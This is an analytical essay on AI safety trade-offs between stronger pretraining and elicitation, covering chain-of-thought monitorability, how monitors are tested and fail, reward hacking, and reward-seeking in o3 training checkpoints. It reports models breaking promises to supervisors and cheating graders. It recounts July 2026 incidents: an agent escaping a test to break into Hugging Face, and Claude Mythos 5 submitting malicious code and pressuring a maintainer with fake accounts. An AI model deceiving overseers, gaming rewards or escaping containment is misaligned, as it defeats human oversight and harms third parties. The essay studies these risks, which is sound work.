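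Christiano also argued that a scaffolded agent can work from a written goal, so its designers don't have to give it a number to maximise. If the hospital instead trained a model to maximise savings, training would reinforce anything that raised the measured savings, including misleading suppliers or buying gloves that fail a year later. Where training was necessary, Christiano favoured process-based reinforcement learning, in which an overseer scores a proposed action on its merits, perhaps after reading a justification, and the reward doesn't depend on what happens afterwards. One commenter replied that this may only move the problem, since an agent trained to win an overseer's approval could learn to exploit the overseer's mistakes.

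In 2023 Christiano thought agents could become about as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. His earlier expectation was about agents built from readable parts, so his change of view is as much evidence about how developers later trained models as about his original argument.

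### Agency from a scaffold and agency from fine-tuning

Writing in 2023 about the strategic implications of language models, Owen Cotton-Barratt asked how an agent built on a base model that only continues text comes to pursue goals. The model might imitate an agent described in its training data, though he thought this mattered little unless people tried hard to bring it about. Fine-tuning might select for goal-directed behaviour because that behaviour earns high scores. Or the designers might write the goal into the scaffold, the software that prompts the model for plans to achieve it.

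He much preferred the scaffold. Its goal and sub-goals exist as text, so people can read and rewrite them. When agency comes from fine-tuning, developers reinforce whatever succeeds, and by default they don't know what goals the agent has acquired.

If fine-tuning has given a model aims of its own, and developers then put it in a scaffold that records its steps in readable text, the model may have a reason to misrepresent its thinking in that text. An overseer would see the same kind of record as from a model without such aims but could trust it less. Readable steps therefore provide much better assurance when the overseer also knows how the developer trained the model.

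Cotton-Barratt advised using fine-tuning to make individual answers helpful and truthful, but not to make a system effective at large tasks in the world. He was also cautious about scaffolds. If software tries many scaffolds on one fixed task and keeps the most successful, it may select for aims that no one wrote down. He was less worried about testing scaffolds on a wide variety of tasks, because that is less likely to favour any particular aim.

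### The objection from end-to-end training

These arguments assume that developers will keep building agents from readable parts. One commenter on Christiano's post, habryka, expected them not to. The commenter thought the fastest way to build agents was to do more end-to-end training in complicated environments, and that the resulting agents would not be especially easy to audit or align. Existing training, habryka argued, already encouraged models to plan internally because it favoured short replies. The commenter also predicted that written reasoning would become less faithful as models improved, and that internal substitutes would replace it.

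One commenter, habryka, questioned whether splitting up tasks even worked, and knew of no natural task where it beat a good prompt. Another offered Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft by writing code, as a counterexample. Its designers had removed parts of the scaffold to see what each contributed, and found that the parts mattered.

Christiano replied that he would bet that the gaps between a model's snap judgements, its written reasoning and its use of tools would widen. He guessed that end-to-end optimisation would make at most a marginal difference. Written reasoning did become far more useful, but he was wrong about end-to-end optimisation. Pachocki (2026) recalls in *An Alien Mind* that in mid-2023, at about the time of this exchange, a project called RLSlow produced the first convincing evidence for large-scale training of reasoning models. Such training soon accounted for much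 of OpenAI's progress.

So habryka was right about the method, though its results were more readable than the objection suggested. Reinforcement learning rewarded models for their final answers, and they reached those answers by writing long chains of thought in human language. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations called this a unique but possibly fragile opportunity for oversight. OpenAI tries to preserve it by not grading the reasoning itself, because a model rewarded for reassuring reasoning would learn to write it regardless of what it then did.

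In the hospital's scaffold, people decide what the steps are and what information each call may receive. That human design is largely gone in a modern reasoning model. The model chooses its own steps, and training has favored choices that led to a good score. People can still read the text, but nothing requires all the relevant information to pass through it.

Christiano's own plan involved losing some visible steps. He wanted developers to use written reasoning and decomposition to get better answers, then train the model to give those answers directly. With each round, the model would no longer need to write out some of its steps. He thought this was acceptable if overseers had approved the work that the model learned from, and he expected a system that always spelled everything out to be uncompetitive.

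Cotton-Barratt had considered a more general form of the same objection. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has called it a "bitter lesson" of AI research that general methods using more computation eventually beat designs based on human knowledge. This seems to imply that hand-built scaffolds will be beaten too. Cotton-Barratt answered that developers could automate the search for better scaffolds and still restrict it to readable ones. The restriction might make the search quicker, because human language already contains many good ideas about how to organise work. But developers did not have to accept it, and end-to-end training worked well without it.

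### How researchers measure monitorability

To test whether a model's reasoning is informative, researchers need cases where they already know something about the model's behaviour. They give the reasoning to a monitor, usually another AI model, and see whether the monitor can work out what they already know. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes the main kinds of test, which OpenAI developed.

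In an intervention test, researchers change the input, such as by adding a hint, and run the model many times with and without the change. If the model gives the hinted answer in 20 percent of runs without the hint and 70 percent with it, the hint has raised the rate by 50 percentage points, and the monitor should be able to detect its influence in the reasoning. In a process test, the model solves problems that have only a few possible routes to a solution, and the monitor has to identify which one it took. In an outcome-property test, the model gets a task with a known feature, such as a programming exercise that has no honest solution, and the monitor has to find evidence that the model used that feature.

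OpenAI's score rewards a monitor for catching real cases and for leaving harmless ones alone. In its basic form it is

score = share of real cases caught × share of harmless cases cleared

A monitor that catches 90 percent of real cases and clears 80 percent of harmless ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything catches all the real cases but clears none of the harmless ones, so it scores zero.

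Tests of monitorability can mislead. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly, that seemed to show monitorability falling late in training. Many of the wrong answers from that period turned out to have nothing to do with sandbagging. The test was counting chance differences between runs as misbehaviour that the monitor had missed. Guan and colleagues now use 60 percent of the runs to decide whether a case shows a real effect and the rest to score it, so the same chance results can't affect both steps. Under the new rule, the period of the apparent fall had too few valid cases to report.

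### A smaller model that reasons for longer

OpenAI had already used its tests to compare small and large models in a study published in December 2025. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the study found that a relatively small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a more powerful system with a short one, and that the smaller model is easier to oversee but needs more computation. This comparison matters most for the proposal and is the closest thing to a direct test of Christiano's claim, since it holds performance roughly equal. However, a small model can't match a larger one on every task by writing more.

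The same study found that longer reasoning was generally more monitorable, but length is only a rough guide. DiffusionGemma, an experimental Google model that refines many words at once, wrote shorter reasoning than its conventional counterpart on every monitorability test. Even so, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* found the two about equally monitorable.

A separate OpenAI study, reported in March 2026, supports the preference for small models that think for longer. It measured controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about what its chain of thought should look like. High controllability is a bad sign for overseers, because a model that can reshape its reasoning on request might also do so without being asked. In two families of open models, the larger ones were somewhat more controllable, though the effect tapered off with size. Controllability fell quickly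 when the models thought for longer.

How much more the smaller model costs to run depends on how much smaller it is and how much more it writes. Roughly,

relative cost = (parameters used per token, smaller ÷ larger) × (tokens written, smaller ÷ larger)

If the smaller model uses a quarter of the larger model's parameters and writes ten times as many tokens, it needs 2.5 times the computation. If it uses a twentieth of the parameters, it needs half the computation for the same ten times as many tokens. But an older model may have as many parameters as its successor, and it then needs about ten times the computation to write ten times as many tokens.

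As with repeated attempts, the extra cost matters mainly at high volume. If the smaller model uses 2.5 times as much computation, a job that costs 10 cents with the larger model costs 25 cents with the smaller one. A hospital choosing a glove supplier once a year wouldn't notice the difference. A company handling a million such jobs a day would pay about $55 million more each year, its customers might wait longer, and its monitors would have ten times as much text to read. The market therefore pushes high-volume services towards strong models with brief reasoning.

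### Stronger pretraining and unwritten reasoning

A weaker model's written steps are useful to an overseer partly because the model needs them to solve the problem. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how this changes as models improve, from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. It used two indirect measures: controllability, and how well a model solves problems when it can't write out any reasoning first.

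Models built on base models with lower perplexity were better at reasoning without writing out their steps, and some changes to network design had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data could increase controllability. The study calls both measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers make them more intelligent. Pachocki, who wants developers to agree on limits to perplexity, co-wrote the study.

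draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence that a base model's perplexity is strongly correlated with what the finished model can do without a chain of thought. The post urges every frontier developer to publish its base models' perplexities together with their "no-CoT time horizons". These measure how long a task a model can complete without writing out its reasoning, in terms of the time a person would need for it.

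There is good reason to expect this link, because training text often contains a result without the working that led to it. To predict the total at the bottom of an invoice, a model has to do the addition within its calculation of the next token. Better prediction therefore requires better calculation without written steps. The correlation alone would be weaker evidence, since newer models differ from older ones in more than their lower loss.

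In the discussion of Christiano's post, one commenter argued that habryka's prediction looked largely false, because language models were poor at combining even two facts internally and would still need to reason in writing. The reply was that a model forced to answer a hard question immediately will usually get it right, and that only the most difficult problems require visible steps. The evidence from 2026 favours the reply, since the range of problems that models can solve without writing out their reasoning keeps growing.

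This gives a reason to limit pretraining in particular, not just capability in general. A weaker model might need to write ten lines to compare two glove prices, while a stronger one might not need to write anything. The stronger model can still show its working if asked, but an overseer can't assume that it needed those steps or that it wrote down everything it did.

If a limit covered only pretraining loss, developers could still find other ways to make models reason without writing. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI has changed its network design so that a model can think for longer before it produces each token of its chain of thought. The change seems to make the models more capable, but it may make the written reasoning sparser and less informative. A developer that had agreed not to pretrain a stronger model would have a strong incentive to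 adopt such a design. The smaller model would then lose part of the safety advantage that justified choosing it.

Tests by a government body support the same conclusion. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make frontier models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the UK's AI Security Institute had anticipated.

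### Whether written reasoning shows what drives a model

A model can write clear, sensible steps and still reach its answer for some other reason. In April 2025 Anthropic researchers gave two models test questions with hints about the answers. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. When the researchers rewarded models in another experiment for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints, the models often wrote false justifications. The hospital's recommendation call might similarly favour offer 7 because of its position in the table but write only about delivery times.

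These percentages may understate how informative the reasoning was. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can influence the written steps even when the model never mentions it. Exame notes that, for some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. The experiments also used short questions, which a model can often answer without much written reasoning.

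An overseer doesn't need a complete account. Guan and colleagues distinguish faithfulness (the text reflects the model's actual calculation) from monitorability (a monitor can predict what it needs to). Their example is a model that does long multiplication and leaves out that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that can supply that fact can still follow the work. An unmentioned hint is a more serious omission because the monitor has no other way to detect it.

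*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) makes a related distinction between the process a model followed and the influences on its answer. It also treats the need for written reasoning as a matter of degree. A hard task may force a model to write out its arithmetic but not why it prefers a particular result. If so, weaker pretraining gives an overseer better information about how the model reached its answer than about its motives. That would leave a gap in the argument about hidden goals, which depends on knowing why the model acts as it does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses this case to explain monitorability, saying that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out.

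Giving a monitor more text doesn't always help either. In a simulation by the UK institute, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken a rule. The monitor missed 19 percent of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51 percent when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI didn't publish the number of records or explain the difference. Exame also mentions other experiments in which reading the reasoning revealed problems that a monitor had missed from the actions alone. Models from the same family may miss similar problems, so the hospital might do better to have a different company's model check the figures and a person look at a sample.

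Researchers can still learn things from a model's incomplete reasoning that they would otherwise have missed. In November 2026 OpenAI looked for written signs that six of its models suspected they were being tested. Depending on the model, the suspicion appeared in 57 to 83.7 percent of attempts on one test, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 percent of examined sessions from real use of Codex, its programming tool. Anyone who saw only the models' actions on that test could easily have assumed that good behaviour there meant good behaviour elsewhere.

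### Whether the reasoning will stay readable

In March 2026, OpenAI published results showing that models had poor control over their own reasoning, which it regarded as good news. Within months, newer models had more control. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports results from more than 13,000 tasks. For chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions to change its reasoning in 1.7 percent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 percent and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9 percent.

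This doesn't show that newer models are hiding anything. Inc. Russia notes that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at avoiding a monitor. But the trend removes one reason for confidence, which was that models couldn't shape their reasoning even when they tried.

The causes are not entirely clear. In March, OpenAI found that further training after pretraining reduced controllability in open models, while its November study found that reinforcement learning could increase it. Both may be right, since the studies covered different models and developers' training methods vary widely. This uncertainty is a problem for the proposal because reinforcement learning is one of the main ways to get more out of a smaller model, but it may damage the readability that makes a smaller model attractive.

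Several other threats to monitoring have little to do with the strength of the base model. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists training that penalises whatever a monitor objects to, accidental grading of the reasoning, and designs that move reasoning out of the text. Rewards for the answer can also change how a model reasons, because the same model writes both. The paper adds badly specified rewards to these threats. OpenAI has admitted that it accidentally graded some reasoning. It found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

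*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes monitoring as a chain of five conditions that must all hold, the last of which is that the monitor catches the harm. It proposes an indicator for each condition that developers could publish. If several indicators worsen at once, the earliest broken condition shows where monitoring first failed. If each condition held 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only about 77 percent of the time. A smaller model that improves one condition may therefore still leave monitoring fairly unreliable.

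Some of the lost readability may be recoverable. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. The measure is mutual information, or how much the reasoning reduces a reader's uncertainty about what the model will do:

information gained = uncertainty before reading − uncertainty after reading

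If a reader thinks approval and rejection are equally likely, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the reasoning makes approval 90 percent likely, the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits, so the reasoning has supplied 0.53 bits of information. The reward doesn't involve a monitor, so it avoids teaching the model to satisfy one.

The researchers tried this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor in different ways, and monitorability improved in all three. It also made unsafe answers easier to predict in models without this problem. These were research models, and a frontier model that can solve a task without writing out its reasoning may be harder to correct. If the method works on frontier models, it would weaken the case for choosing a smaller one, because developers could train the larger model the same way.

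## How pushing a smaller model harder can add risk

Reinforcement learning accounts for much of what developers have gained without better pretraining, but it is also the form of elicitation most likely to train bad behaviour into a model. Developers would probably use more reinforcement learning if they agreed to stop pretraining stronger models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese account of Kaplan's reply to Pachocki, Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could have this effect, and that flawed rewards can directly produce agents that chase scores or act against their developers' aims. The limit might then only move risk to a later stage of training.

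### How a flawed reward teaches a model to chase scores

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, gives the example of a coding agent that receives a numerical reward for each attempt. The reward is the number of test cases the code passes plus a mark from a reward model, a second model that judges the work. The developer wants good software but can only reward passed tests and a favourable judgement. A program can earn both without being good software, for instance by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected answers.

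Suppose honest attempts at a hard exercise pass the tests 20 percent of the time, cheating passes 90 percent of the time, and the model cheats in 1 percent of its attempts. Out of 10,000 attempts, 1,980 honest ones and 90 cheating ones pass, so cheating accounts for 4.3 percent of the successes. If each round of training makes the model's next attempts resemble the successful ones, it will cheat in 4.3 percent of attempts after one round, 48 percent after three, and 95 percent after five. Real training changes a model far less at each step, but in the same direction.

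Biologists describe this kind of selection with the Price equation. Its simplest form, with reward in place of reproductive success, is

change in how common a trait is = covariance of the trait with reward ÷ average reward

In the example, dividing the covariance of 0.0069 by the average reward of 0.207 gives the first round's rise of about 3.3 percentage points. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived the equation for reinforcement learning and found that its estimates closely tracked how traits changed in language models during training. The trait can be anything that tends to go with success, even if the reward isn't based on it. If the model happens to ignore a restriction in its successful attempts, ignoring restrictions becomes more common. Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking".

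How much cheating grows depends heavily on the difficulty of the task. If honest attempts passed 80 percent of the time instead of 20, five rounds would raise cheating from 1 percent to only 1.8 percent. If the task were impossible to do honestly, every success would be a cheat. This is a particular problem for the proposal because a developer who wants a weaker model to match a stronger one has to train it on tasks it rarely gets right, where cheating has its biggest advantage. Easier starting tasks and expert examples would reduce that advantage, and a weaker model may also be worse at finding ways to cheat.

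### What happened to o3 during its training

A model that has learned one way to cheat on one kind of test has only a narrow bad habit. Researchers worry more about reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader (the process that scores it) will reward, and does that. A reward-seeker may never cheat, and as long as the grader rewards good behaviour, it behaves exactly like a model that wants to do what its developers intended. Ordinary tests therefore can't tell the two apart.

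Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. The team, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a single reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers made two copies of each version and trained both on invented news articles, memos, style guides and similar documents. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers one way of writing a piece of code and users who prefer another. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

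grader gap = rate of a feature when the grader likes it and users don't − rate when users like it and the grader doesn't

If a model uses the feature 70 percent of the time in the first case and 30 percent in the second, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. The features were style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. The documents described only each party's preferences, not how AI models behave, so the models had no behaviour to imitate.

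The researchers had first tried a simpler design, with documents that described only one party's preference. It failed because models tended to infer that other parties wanted the same thing, so a model that adopted the grader's style might have been trying to please its users. They also avoided stating the preferences in a prompt, because a capable model may recognise this as a test and answer accordingly.

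Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided with the grader against both users and OpenAI's leadership more than earlier versions did. How much the models favored one of the other parties over another changed comparatively little. One of those parties was an invented European law on coding style, included as a control. The training therefore made the model more responsive to its grader in particular, rather than to authority in general.

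Højmark and colleagues then replaced the style preferences with a more consequential choice between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, but it needed that tool to finish the task. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that wants the task finished.

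| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it expected the grader to reward finishing | Broke its promise when it expected the grader to reward honesty | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late version kept its promise 91 percent of the time when it expected honesty to score well. After the documents about finishing the task, it broke its promise 87 percent of the time. That was close to its rate before it had seen any documents, so those documents had not made an honest model dishonest. The model would probably have done well on a safety test that obviously graded honesty.

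All the versions came from one run on the same base model, so stronger pretraining can't explain the change. The study is therefore the most direct evidence that elicitation can add a risk of its own. The change would also have been hard to notice in the model's written reasoning. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late versions both wrote about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts and took actions aimed at them in 39 to 42 percent. Anthropic saw something similar when it monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8. It found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

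The released o3 also had safety training, so these percentages don't describe the product that people used. The measure seems sound. The researchers applied it to models that Redwood Research had deliberately trained to cheat, and the gap for one, gpt-oss-120b, was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), adds that a second model, Kimi K2.5, changed far less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned the cheating less thoroughly.

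In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a project for a training course, and Olmo 3 probably had far less reinforcement learning than o3. Olmo 3 may also be too weak to reason well about graders. If so, the result is mildly good news for smaller models. Højmark and colleagues expect models that better understand their own situation to discover reward-seeking more readily, even with the same amount of reinforcement learning, so stronger pretraining could also contribute to the problem.

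### Why more varied training may not help

One natural remedy is to train on a wider variety of tasks, since a trick that fools one grader usually fails with another. But a model that has learned to work out what each grader rewards can do so on any task. Suppose a developer can run 10,000 training tasks. If they are all of one kind, the model can practise a trick specific to that kind 10,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 100 kinds, it can practise each specific trick only 100 times, but it can still practise working out what the grader rewards on all 10,000.

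*Physics of RL* explores this idea with a mathematical toy model. In the model, the rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before that reasoning comes to dominate. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability can be offset by multiplying the variety by a roughly constant factor.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same total computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking.

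A model that does what the developer intended will also score well across environments, as long as the rewards are sound. The prediction is therefore most worrying when many of the rewards are flawed in different ways, because then only a reward-seeking model scores well on all of them. To have an existing model take over a stronger model's work, a developer would need to train it for many kinds of job and would probably have to build the graders quickly.

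### How far the bad behaviour spreads

Score-chasing would matter much less if it stayed within training and tests. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic experiment from August 2026 that gives some evidence that it might. Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude, which they called Hacker Opus, on the worst training environments they could find, including tasks that rewarded cheating. The model cheated and hacked on graded tasks, but it did no worse than the ordinary model on behaviour tests unrelated to hacking or grading, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet.

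However, Anthropic could get Hacker Opus to do these things by saying that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible. This could be a problem for readable scaffolds, many of which include an automatic checker. The hospital in the previous section used one call to the model to check the figures that other calls had extracted. A model trained this way might treat that check as a grader and try to satisfy it instead of getting the figures right.

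The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, whose view *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* also discusses, distinguishes reflexes from goal-seeking. A reflex, such as a clickbait style of writing, carries over from training into ordinary use because the model does it without thinking. A complicated plan to cheat a benchmark makes sense only in that benchmark, so it shouldn't carry over. Consistent with this, two models with poor reputations on benchmarks never tried anything of the kind in nostalgebraist's everyday use. But a rare disaster wouldn't show up in one person's daily work, and long jobs with automatic checks are much more like benchmarks than conversations are.

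Developers can also use reinforcement learning to improve a model's behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that OpenAI added to a model's reinforcement learning data realistic conversations that rewarded truthfulness, fairness and similar traits. These conversations made up only a small share of the data, but the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, which covered behaviour such as deception and reward hacking. Training on health conversations alone also improved results on tests unrelated to health.

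In recent models, developers seem to have made progress on cheating in particular. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from Gray Swan, an AI security company that tested how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 percent of the time, the lowest rate of any model tested. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1 percent of the time, while models from several other developers cheated at least 10 percent of the time. The leading developers use a lot of reinforcement learning, so heavy use of it doesn't have to produce frequent cheating on tests like these.

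Even a low rate of cheating adds up over a long job. If an agent has 100 independent chances to cheat and takes each with a probability of 0.8 percent, it will cheat at least once about 55 percent of the time. At 4.1 percent per chance, it will almost certainly cheat at least once.

### The incidents of July 2026

*Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, an OpenAI agent using several of the company's models, which had this kind of training, left a cybersecurity test that was supposed to be isolated and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had relaxed some of the usual restrictions to find out what the models could do, which helps explain why nothing stopped them, but not why they went outside the test.

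*Mysteries Of AI Generalization* links the incident to reinforcement learning on automatically graded tasks, many of which seemed faulty or impossible and so mainly trained models to cheat. This is a commentator's interpretation, and OpenAI may see the cause differently. Anthropic's experiment gives this interpretation some support, because Hacker Opus also chose to hack when researchers placed it in a simulation of the conditions that led to the Hugging Face attack.

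In the other incident, during an AISI test that same month, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model had internet access and its cyber safeguards were off. AISI reported that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", which does not explain its cause. When AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the rate of attacks did not fall, so the model had probably not just mistaken a real person for part of the test.

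A model has to be both inclined and able to do something like this. If it tries in 10 percent of tests and succeeds in 5 percent of its attempts, an incident occurs in 0.5 percent of tests. A stronger base model that succeeds half the time raises the incident rate to 5 percent. If flawed rewards also make the model try in 40 percent of tests, the rate reaches 20 percent.

The incidents are therefore evidence of risk from both strong base models and reinforcement learning with badly designed rewards. The evidence from o3 and Hacker Opus suggests that reinforcement learning can create the inclination. The ability came partly from pretraining and partly from the same later training, since developers use reinforcement learning to teach programming and cybersecurity. A limit on pretraining would hold back only some of the ability and wouldn't affect the inclination. It would still help, because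 developers have a chance to notice when a model tries to break out and fails.

### Misalignment scores by model size

Anthropic's own measurements suggest that weaker models generally behave worse than stronger ones, so developers may have less room to tolerate harm from extra training. IT之家 lists the automated misalignment scores, where lower is better, from the company's recent system cards, the reports it publishes with its models.

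| Model, smallest first | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

In audits of this kind, one AI model tests another in many invented situations, and a third scores the transcripts for bad behaviour. Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released in 2025, uses a scale from 1 to 10. If these scores use the same scale, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2 differ by about 6 percent of the range. An average also doesn't show how bad the worst cases are. On that scale, a score of 2.67 could mean that most conversations had minor problems, or that about 81 percent were perfect and 19 percent were as bad as possible.

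Larger models may score better on safety tests simply because they are better at recognising them, and Kaplan cautions that growing awareness of evaluations makes results harder to interpret. Suppose two models would both misbehave 10 percent of the time when they don't suspect a test, and never when they do. If the smaller one recognises 30 percent of tests and the larger one 70 percent, their measured rates will be 7 and 3 percent, even though the two models are equally safe.

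Awareness of being tested can also make models behave worse in tests than in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reason about how they are being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI found this surprising and suggests that it depends partly on what a model takes the test to be measuring. If a model interprets an obstacle as a puzzle it is meant to solve, it may ignore a warning that it would respect in real use. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remain somewhat useful for comparing models.

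The Claude scores are moderate evidence that a larger model can behave at least as well as a smaller one from the same developer. But they don't compare models at equal performance, because Haiku 5.5 can't do the same work as Fable 5.2. To make that comparison, Anthropic could give a smaller model enough extra reinforcement learning to match Fable 5.2 in one field, such as programming, and then measure the grader gap of both. If the smaller model were more reward-seeking, that would be a serious argument against limiting only pretraining.

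### Many agents and no one responsible

A developer can avoid more training by splitting work among many copies of an existing model, but this can add risk. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), by Srinivasan and colleagues, studied cooperative teams of agents that had all been through safety training. On software and consulting tasks, teams could act less safely than a single agent, and much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on.

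People do this too. The study cites experiments on bystanders by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, and research on the organisational failures behind the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. It also builds on work by Shen and colleagues, who found that good behaviour in individual models may not carry over to groups.

This weakens one argument for scaffolds, that extra checks make a system safer. Suppose a careful checker catches 90 percent of errors. Two such checkers working independently would let only 1 percent through. But if each relies on the other and catches only 60 percent, they let 16 percent through, more than the 10 percent that one careful checker would miss.

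Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably solve the problem in the experiments. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification for the team. Either would be easy to add to a scaffold.

The hospital's scaffold is less prone to this failure than a team of agents with a shared goal, because its calls are narrow and separate and a manager makes the decision. The risk is greater when agents can talk to each other and divide up the work as they like. Teams can also be more capable of harm than single agents. Earlier work cited in *Aligning AI Teams* found that teams exploited previously unknown software flaws substantially more often.

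### Which methods add the most risk

The elicitation methods below are ordered from least to most likely to add risk beyond what the added capability itself brings. This order is a judgement, because nobody seems to have compared all the main methods at equal performance.

| Method | How it could add risk |
|---|---|
| Clearer prompts and better background information | Hardly at all, since the model and its access stay the same |
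| A fixed scaffold of narrow, readable steps | Errors pass from one step to the next if nobody checks them |
| Longer reasoning with access to tools | Mistakes and cheating can affect real systems |
| Many attempts with an automatic checker | Answers that fool the checker get through, though the model doesn't learn from them |
| Teams of agents that organise their own work | Each agent leaves the checking to the others |
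| Fine-tuning on examples | Bad examples in one area can affect behaviour elsewhere |
| Reinforcement learning with carefully tested rewards | The model may still learn to please the grader |
| Reinforcement learning on results, with many hastily built graders | The model learns to cheat, and perhaps to seek reward in general |

Fine-tuning ranks fairly low in the table because of experiments that *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes. In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to give dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. But when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a cybersecurity class, the model could learn to supply it without this wider change. Developers can at least read fine-tuning examples before training, whereas in reinforcement learning the model produces its own, far too many for people to read.

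A developer could use only the methods in the upper half of the table, which leave the model itself unchanged. But without more reinforcement learning, an existing model would probably fall well short of its possible successor.

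## What waiting costs and what builds up meanwhile

During a limit on frontier training, factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep finding better methods, so developers would have more to put into their next run when the limit ended. This unused potential, or overhang, could undo some of the safety gained by waiting.

### Three kinds of overhang

The best-known kind of overhang is chips that developers own but have not used for a large training run. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* gives the example of a hypothetical worldwide ban on AI progress that lasts five years and then ends completely. Hardware would keep improving during the ban, so as soon as it ended, developers could train with far more computation than anyone had used before.

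A training limit adds to this overhang even if no chip sits idle. In 2026, demand for AI agents was so high that rental prices for four-year-old H100 chips began to rise sharply after a long decline, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). Under a limit, developers would use their chips to serve customers, but they could later use many of those chips for a training run if they were willing to turn customers away.

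Another kind of overhang consists of methods that researchers have discovered but nobody has applied at scale. Christiano recalls that several people independently found the benefits of written reasoning within two months of GPT-3's release in 2020, and that OpenAI staff had discussed the idea even earlier. It did not spread then, partly because few people had access to the model and partly because it didn't yet work very well. Epoch AI found that when developers later trained reasoning models, performance jumped once and then improved two to three times as fast as that of other models. A limit on large training runs also adds to this overhang, since researchers can test a new network design on small models and save it for the next large one.

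Untried elicitation is the only kind of overhang that a limit reduces, because developers with no larger model on the way would work harder on the ones they had. But much of that work would carry over to later models. Developers can use a scaffold, a set of practice tasks or a well-tested grader built for an old model with its successor from the first day, so the successor would improve faster than it otherwise would.

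### Christiano's estimate

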